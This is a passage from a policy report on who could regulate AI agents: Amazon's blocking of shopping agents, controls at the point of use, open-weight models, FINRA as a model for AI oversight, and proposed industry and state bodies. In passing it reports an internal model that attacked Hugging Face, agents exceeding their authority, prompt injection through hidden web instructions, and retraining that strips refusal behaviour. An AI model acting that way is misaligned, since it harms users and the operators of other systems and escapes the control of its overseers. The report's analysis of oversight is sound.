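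The court also confirmed in a footnote that Amazon can still make its own customers agree not to use agents. Goldman points out that this moves the legal risk from the agent's developer to the shopper. A website might close a customer's account for breaking its terms, but it is unlikely to sue thousands of its own customers. He is also uneasy about a web where people have to check every site's terms before using ordinary software.

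Finally, a website can block agents with technology, without a judge's permission. On 10 September the Ninth Circuit rejected another attempt by Amazon to stop Perplexity, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Ten days later Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that people who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating terms they had agreed to. Amazon also filed a new version of its complaint against Perplexity, this time relying on contract law.

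Amazon said Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' passwords. Meta had already said the agent could use passwords in secure storage but could not see them. The dispute is at least partly about safety, because a stolen Amazon password could let a thief spend a customer's money.

But Amazon also has commercial reasons to keep agents out. It earned $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, according to FashionUnited's *US judge bans AI bot from shopping on Amazon*, and an agent that goes straight to a product may skip the adverts. Amazon also has its own shopping agents. The Ninth Circuit found Amazon's evidence of security risks weak. Only one of the risks its expert described involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon.

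A gatekeeper that controls access for commercial reasons may not help to enforce a safety standard. Since March 2026, Amazon's terms have required agents to identify themselves. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents. If an agent that identifies itself is blocked anyway, its developer has little reason to be honest or to pay for a safety certificate.

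eMarketer's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* predicts that Amazon will eventually have to let some agents in, because customers could go to retailers such as Walmart and Target that are more willing to work with AI companies. If it does, Amazon could set conditions for entry, such as a signature and an approved payment method. A small shop would find it harder to set conditions, because an AI company could do without it.

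### Controls at the point of use

Ansari studied how companies and governments can control AI once it is trained and in use. He rated 20 methods of monitoring use, verifying what is running and enforcing limits. For 15 of them, the basic technology was already in commercial use.

The rating only means that the technology exists. Ansari found the methods adequate when the deployer cooperates and its users have low or medium technical ability, but found none adequate against a state with advanced capabilities that runs the AI itself. The ratings are mostly one researcher's judgement. A second person rated seven of the methods and agreed exactly on five.

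The deployer's honesty matters because the deployer often controls the evidence of compliance. A hospital might require its suppliers to run only a certified version of a model, but a supplier could claim to do so while running a cheaper one. Attestation is meant to prevent this by having a computer produce a signed statement of what software it is running. But if the supplier controls both the computer and the signing key, the hospital still has to trust the supplier. Someone independent has to issue the keys and check the equipment.

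Enforcement is a serious problem for self-regulation. An industry group could appoint an independent certifier, but its members would have to pay for a certifier that might fail them, and they could leave the group if it did. Ansari notes that governments acting together could set up shared certification authorities, which no country could create alone.

### Open-weight models on private hardware

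People who run open-weight models on their own computers are the hardest to hold to a private standard, because no model provider can read the agent's requests and no cloud host can close the account. A small company could afford the equipment. A model with 400 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, takes up about 200 gigabytes of memory and would fit on one server with four 80-gigabyte chips.

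The operator can also retrain the model. Ansari found that this can remove built-in safety limits, such as the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Controls outside the model can still work, because a bank can refuse a payment and a website can block a visit whatever model the agent uses.

These operators differ in how much they depend on others. A hospital might run an open-weight model on its own servers to keep patients' records private, but it still needs insurance, suppliers and its patients' trust, so a standard backed by insurers or large customers could influence it. Somebody who runs an agent anonymously from home may need none of these. If that agent only sends abusive emails or looks for weaknesses in other people's servers, only the companies that carry or receive its traffic could stop it, and they may not know that it is an agent.

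The site that distributes a model could remove it, but couldn't delete copies that people had already downloaded. The developer could attach safety conditions to the model's licence, but would have to identify whoever broke them in order to enforce them. A private standard is therefore almost impossible to enforce against an anonymous operator.

### An agent that buys gloves and changes a file

Suppose a dental clinic asks its agent to order latex-free gloves. The agent runs on a commercial model and has access to the clinic's shared drive. It buys $600 worth of gloves from an online supplier, then opens the patient files to estimate how many the clinic will need next month. While updating its notes, it accidentally overwrites one patient's record, deleting a latex allergy warning.

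Several private rules apply to the purchase. The supplier's website can check the agent's signature. If the clinic set a limit of $1,000, a signed mandate can prove it, and the payment system can refuse a larger order. The bank can see from the card token that an agent made the purchase. If the gloves are wrong, the clinic will notice when they arrive and can dispute the charge. The agent needs both the supplier and the bank to complete the order, and both stand to lose money if something goes wrong.

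The change to the patient's record involves no supplier or bank. Web Bot Auth doesn't apply because the agent isn't visiting a public website, and the payment schemes don't apply because nobody is paying. If the agent reached the drive through MCP, the server may have checked for a valid access token, which the agent had because the clinic had given it permission to change files on the drive. The model provider might have processed the request to save the file, but the request would have looked like routine office work.

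AIUC-1 is the only private standard in the table that addresses this kind of mistake. If the clinic's supplier had got the agent certified, an auditor would have looked for controls against unauthorised actions. But the auditor would have tested the agent before the accident, perhaps with different files and permissions, and nobody from the scheme would have been monitoring the agent when it saved the record.

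The clinic could have prevented the mistake by letting the agent read patient files but not change them. It could also have used software like Joshi and colleagues' prototype, which checks every action before it happens. The software reduces each request to an actor, an action and a target (here, the purchasing agent, "change" and a patient record) and blocks it unless a rule allows it. The model plays no part in the decision, so a confused or manipulated agent cannot override the rule. Each check took less than a hundredth of a second in early measurements, although the prototype only simulated checking the agent's credentials.

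The clinic has some reason to buy such software, because a patient who has an allergic reaction might sue. But the patient bears most of the harm, and the missing warning might go unnoticed for years. None of the six gatekeepers would refuse to serve the clinic for not using the software, unless an insurer or a large customer required it.

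## Could an industry body under government supervision do the job?

An industry body could probably police the leading AI developers if the law made them join it and a government agency supervised it. American stockbrokers have answered to such a body for decades, and its record is respectable but far from clean. In 2026 AI companies and the White House tried to copy it. The version the companies now plan would have no legal backing or government supervision, and it would mainly deal with new models before release.

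### How FINRA controls stockbrokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, non-profit body that writes rules for stockbrokers, inspects them and punishes violations. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets, supervises it. The law requires firms that trade shares for the public to belong to FINRA, with a few exceptions. FINRA has about 3,200 member firms, which employ more than 600,000 registered brokers.

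Congress did not make membership compulsory until 1983. A 1938 law, the Maloney Act, let brokers form associations to police themselves, and FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), opened the next year. Firms could stay out, but most dealers had a good reason to join because the law let NASD's members deny outsiders the discounts that dealers gave one another.

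FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a member, and it can bar a person from the industry for life. Expulsion usually ends a firm's business with the public, so firms of any size have a lot to lose.

The SEC can overrule FINRA. FINRA generally needs the SEC's approval to change a rule, and a broker that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Genesco's banks, by contrast, could appeal Visa's penalty only to Visa. In November 2024 an appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The judges thought a private body probably could not hold that power alone. An AI body that could keep a model off the American market would probably need similar review.

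The industry pays FINRA's costs, which exceed $1 billion a year. FINRA has about 4,000 staff, compared with the European AI Office's 125, and doesn't have to follow civil service pay scales.

### FINRA's record

In 2016, an unusually busy year, FINRA imposed $174 million in fines, expelled 24 firms and barred 517 people. Its fines in 2023 totaled about half as much. In 2021 FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, the largest fine it had ever imposed, for misleading customers, suffering outages and letting unqualified customers trade options. The fine was about 6% of Robinhood's revenue the year before. California's maximum fine under SB 53 would be a far smaller share of a large AI developer's revenue.

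These figures don't show how much misconduct FINRA prevents. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found that about 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct. About half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44% of the advisers who did found another job in the industry within a year. FINRA could have barred more of them. Still, the study was possible because FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary records, and there is no comparable register for AI agents.

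NASD's worst failure involved share prices on the Nasdaq market, which dealers then quoted in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers hardly ever used odd eighths for 70 of the 100 most actively traded shares. This kept the gap between the buying and selling prices to at least 25 cents, when it could have been 12.5, so someone who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would lose at least $250 instead of $125. The SEC concluded in 1996 that NASD had failed to police the dealers, who had too much influence over it. NASD agreed to spend another $100 million on enforcement over five years and to give the public more seats on its board.

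FINRA inherited those safeguards, and its public governors must outnumber its industry governors. But in November 2026 it asked the SEC to allow an industry majority, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). If the SEC agrees, AI companies that want a body "like FINRA" will be able to cite a much weaker model than the one their supporters usually describe.

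FINRA also missed large frauds. Its 2009 review found that it had received warnings about the financier Allen Stanford's $7 billion fraud as early as 2003 and had not followed them up properly. Bernard Madoff ran an even larger fraud from a firm that FINRA inspected. But the SEC had also received detailed warnings about Madoff, so these cases don't show that a public agency would have done better. Steele (2026), in an article for the Roosevelt Institute on the lessons of financial crises, concludes that self-regulatory organisations can have a narrow role in AI but cannot replace public oversight.

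### Hassabis's proposal

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which proposes an American standards body modelled on FINRA. The federal government would oversee the body, and industry would provide most of the money. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI.

The body would work in the following way:

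1. It sets a group of tests, and any model that scores above certain thresholds counts as "frontier-class".
2. The developer gives the body access to the model up to 30 days before release.
3. The body checks whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, whether it deceives people, and whether it tries to get round its safety limits.
4. Developers take part voluntarily at first. Once the checks have proved reliable, a frontier model has to pass them before its developer can release it in the United States.

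Test scores are an improvement on the computing thresholds in California and the EU, because a model that reaches the same ability with less computing would still be covered. Hassabis also suggested updating the tests every quarter. The developers would help write them at first, but the body would eventually write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Models from start-ups and universities would be exempt unless they reached the test-score thresholds.

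The weak point is that the body would review models before release. OpenAI did not plan to release the internal model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so this review would not have applied to it. Hassabis did want developers to work with the body on critical weaknesses found after release. He also thought the body could go well beyond testing and coordinate a slowdown in development if the danger became serious enough.

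Hassabis said his talks with the administration had been "very positive" and that he wanted the body running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

### The government drops out

The administration had already issued an executive order in June that created the first federal review framework for frontier models (Liu, 2026, *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*). Days after Hassabis published his plan, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet models with industry's help. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was involved in the proposal.

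The companies seemed to want such a body too. Axios reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, like Hassabis, wanted one that could limit access to systems it considered too dangerous. But Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, noted that the three men disagreed about how much the federal government should be involved.

The White House then circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation for developers of the most advanced models. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that the order had stalled. Even if the president had signed it, the new organisation would probably have lacked FINRA's main strength, compulsory membership, because Congress, not the president, made brokers join.

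The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that AI companies had been discussing a standards body even before Amodei's call for a slowdown. By late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a "Standards Authority for Frontier AI" without government oversight, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). It would set standards for testing models before release and reporting incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. The companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, but they had not decided, or at least not published, its enforcement powers. They had not announced a launch by early December.

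On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate agreement at the White House, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Each company promised to monitor what its models can do and to give its safety staff enough authority to stop the models hacking other systems. Outside auditors would assess these controls, and a committee of each company's board would review reports on them. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced enforcement mechanism.

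*Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reported that President Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other". Nuclear operators policed one another with some success, but a federal agency could close their plants. No agency has that power over the signatories, and nothing in the announcement lets one company inspect another.

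### How the plans compare with FINRA

| Body or agreement | Who has to take part | Sanctions | Supervisor | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Nearly all stockbrokers, by law | Fines, suspension, expulsion | SEC | Industry |
| Hassabis's body | Nobody at first; later, anyone releasing a frontier model in the US | Later, no US release | Federal government | Mostly industry |
| White House draft | Developers of the most advanced models | Unpublished | SEC, in the July proposal | Unpublished |
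| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Nobody | None announced | None | Unannounced |
| Joint Commitment | Nobody, though six companies signed | None | None | Probably each company |

A voluntary body cannot impose a penalty larger than the cost of leaving it. Suppose a developer expects a new model to earn $6 billion a year, and the body asks for a month's delay to fix a dangerous flaw. The delay would cost about $500 million. If resigning would cost $100 million in lost goodwill, the developer will resign and release the model. If a law kept models the body had not approved off the American market, and that market supplied half of the expected income, defying the body would cost $3 billion a year, so the developer would fix the flaw.

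Hassabis's plan would eventually have reached this second position. The Standards Authority has no obvious way to reach it, because the companies cannot pass a law and, as Duball notes, President Trump opposes federal legislation.

### Five questions for the designers

Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy wrote the most detailed assessment of these plans, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026), for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Nguyen was previously chief AI officer at the NSA, and Tabassi was chief AI adviser at NIST. The three accepted that a body like FINRA could work but thought its designers had left five questions open.

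The first is independence from the companies that pay. Like Cohere's chief executive, Nguyen and colleagues point to the credit rating agencies, which lost the public's trust in 2008. A majority of public governors may not solve this, since they can have conflicts of interest too.

The second is national security. FINRA's inspectors don't discover state secrets, but an AI evaluator might find that a model can break into a power grid. Foreign spies would want that information, as well as the evaluator's access to every leading developer's unreleased models. If intelligence agencies took control of the evaluator to protect it, the public might learn very little about its work.

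Nguyen and colleagues also ask whether anyone outside the United States would accept the body's decisions. Officials in Brussels or Tokyo may not trust an American body that American companies fund. The public may not trust it either if it tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons but ignores privacy and jobs.

The fourth question concerns access and staff. Evaluators currently see a model only if its developer lets them, usually under a confidentiality agreement and for one release at a time. Most people who know how to test these models already work for the companies that develop them.

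The last question, measurement, may be the hardest. FINRA can check whether a broker took a customer's money, but no comparable test can yet establish that an agent is safe. Models soon get top marks on existing tests, results are often less certain than they look, and the next change to a model can make its certificate out of date.

### Splitting the body into three

Nguyen and colleagues propose separating three jobs that Hassabis would give to one body. For example, an agent might be tested on whether it obeys hostile instructions hidden in a web page. One organisation, which would take no money from AI companies, would decide how many attacks the agent must resist. The companies would pay for the shared testing equipment, such as a collection of fake websites, through an engineering group like MLCommons. Public-interest institutions would then run the test. Nguyen and colleagues suggest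 pairing RAND, which has experience of secret defence research, with the Center for Democracy & Technology, which works on civil rights.

This arrangement uses the companies' money where it can do the least harm. If a developer built a poor set of fake websites, outsiders could notice and add better ones, but they would find it much harder to notice that a developer had privately persuaded someone to lower the pass mark.

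The history of the rating agencies suggests that such a separation would meet resistance. In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 to have a board assign agencies to many new bonds, so that issuers could no longer choose the most generous agency. The final law replaced this with a study, and the SEC never adopted the Senate's plan. The Indian audit trial later produced good evidence for a similar arrangement.

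Nguyen and colleagues would also have developers commit money and access together for several years, so they couldn't end access after an unwelcome result. The access would include models used only inside the company, which would cover the kind of model that attacked Hugging Face. They would have evaluators certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single version of a model, which suits agents that change every few weeks.

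Their plan has two large gaps. It requires neutral funding, but they do not name a source. They also describe in detail how to produce a trustworthy finding, but do not say who would punish a developer that ignored it.

### What supporters say

Supporters have a good argument that an industry body could hire the talent it needs. Hassabis argues that the body would need a lot of money, probably mostly from industry, to attract world-class staff and pay for the computing power that large tests need. A body with 200 evaluators on $400,000 each would spend $80 million a year on salaries. Split among five developers, that is $16 million each, or 0.08% of revenue for a company with sales of $20 billion. A government could afford this too, but civil service pay rules often make it hard to offer such high salaries.

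There is also a reasonable case for a voluntary start, because nobody yet knows which tests predict dangerous behaviour. A law that required today's tests could make bad ones permanent. A voluntary trial lets evaluators discard the tests that don't work before anyone has to pass them to sell a product. But this argument holds only if a set date or event ends the trial, and neither the Standards Authority nor the Joint Commitment has announced one.

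Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the White House agreement "in many ways a positive step" but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta signed the agreement, told reporters it was only a start, according to Duball. The agreement also leaves room for later federal legislation, as Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) points out.

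Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objected that the agreement lets AI companies decide how much oversight they get. That seems right, because a company that writes its own controls, hires its own auditor and reports to its own board can keep every promise with a fairly weak programme. The agreement may still be useful if it leads to published audits that outsiders can compare, or if a court later treats the promises as evidence of what a careful developer would do.

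### Private regulators that compete

The government could also supervise several private bodies instead of one. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in 2019. The government would set a target, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private regulators to meet it. Each AI company would have to hire one of them and follow its rules. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any whose clients missed the target.

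Competition among regulators could easily reward leniency, as it did among the companies that scan merchants' websites for the card brands. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by checking results. That works only if there are enough accidents to tell a lax regulator from a good one. Suppose the target is at most one serious accident a year among a regulator's clients, and a lax regulator's clients average two. If accidents happen independently, the lax regulator will meet the target by luck in about 41% of years, while a good one whose clients average one will miss it in 26%. If the target were at most 100 small accidents a year, a regulator whose clients averaged 200 would almost never meet it.

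Regulatory markets therefore look better suited to the frequent, modest mistakes of agents in use, such as wrong orders and leaked records, than to catastrophes. They would also cover deployers if the law required them to hire a regulator. The government would still need accurate figures on accidents, and a company that pays its regulator may prefer a lenient one.

California considered a weaker version in SB 813, which stalled in 2025. As introduced that year, the bill would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI systems. Certification would have been voluntary, and certified developers would have had some protection from lawsuits over injuries. Like Washington State's card-security law, the bill could have protected a careless company that found a lax certifier.

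A bill in Congress from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would use "independent verification organisations". The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that the bill would attract money and staff to a field in which a few small groups, such as METR and Apollo Research, depend on whatever access they can negotiate. ARI would accept private checkers only if the government approves them and keeps the power to act when they fail. ARI also opposes any federal law that overrides state laws without meeting those conditions.

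### Evaluators inside the companies

California may soon go further than any of the industry's plans. On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026), which would strengthen SB 53. Under the bill, the state would assign independent evaluators to work inside developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research.

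Developers would have to assess the risk of catastrophe before they use a model internally, as well as before they release it. They would have to report incidents like those of summer 2026 within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The state's emergency office could issue emergency orders to contain an incident. These provisions address most of the complaints about SB 53 after the Hugging Face attack, but the legislature has only just begun considering the bill.

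If the state assigned the evaluators, a developer could not choose a lenient one. Working on site should also help the evaluators notice problems between formal tests. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations at least two inspectors at every American nuclear plant and moves them after at most seven years so they don't grow too close to the staff.

That precaution is sensible. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why its supervisors had missed the problems that led to the financial crisis. Beim found that examiners stationed at the big banks had become too deferential to them, and one person he interviewed had seen this happen within three weeks. An evaluator who works with a developer's engineers every day and may want a job at the company will face the same pressure.

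### Who would supervise agents in use?

Most of these plans apply only to developers, not to the organizations that use their agents. Hassabis's body would see how a model behaves in a test, but not which files a dental clinic lets its agent change. The Standards Authority's reporting rules could bring in reports of accidents involving agents in use, though presumably only those its members hear about. The White House agreement covers the signatories' own controls. AB 1's evaluators would work at the developers, though an emergency order might require a developer to restrict a model that customers were already using.

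FINRA's own rules reach further in one respect, because they apply to the firm that uses the software. Robinhood used what it called "option account approval bots" to decide which customers could trade options, with little human supervision. The bots approved thousands of people who didn't qualify. FINRA did not need a special rule for bots or authority over whoever wrote the software, because Robinhood was responsible for the approvals.

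If a broker's AI agent placed trades that a customer had not authorised, FINRA could likewise demand the agent's records, fine the broker and, in a bad enough case, expel it. In its December 2025 oversight report, FINRA warned members about agents that exceed their authority or act without human approval, and about decisions that are hard to trace. If a travel agency's agent booked flights that a customer had not authorised, no similar body could demand the agent's records, because travel agencies don't have to belong to one.
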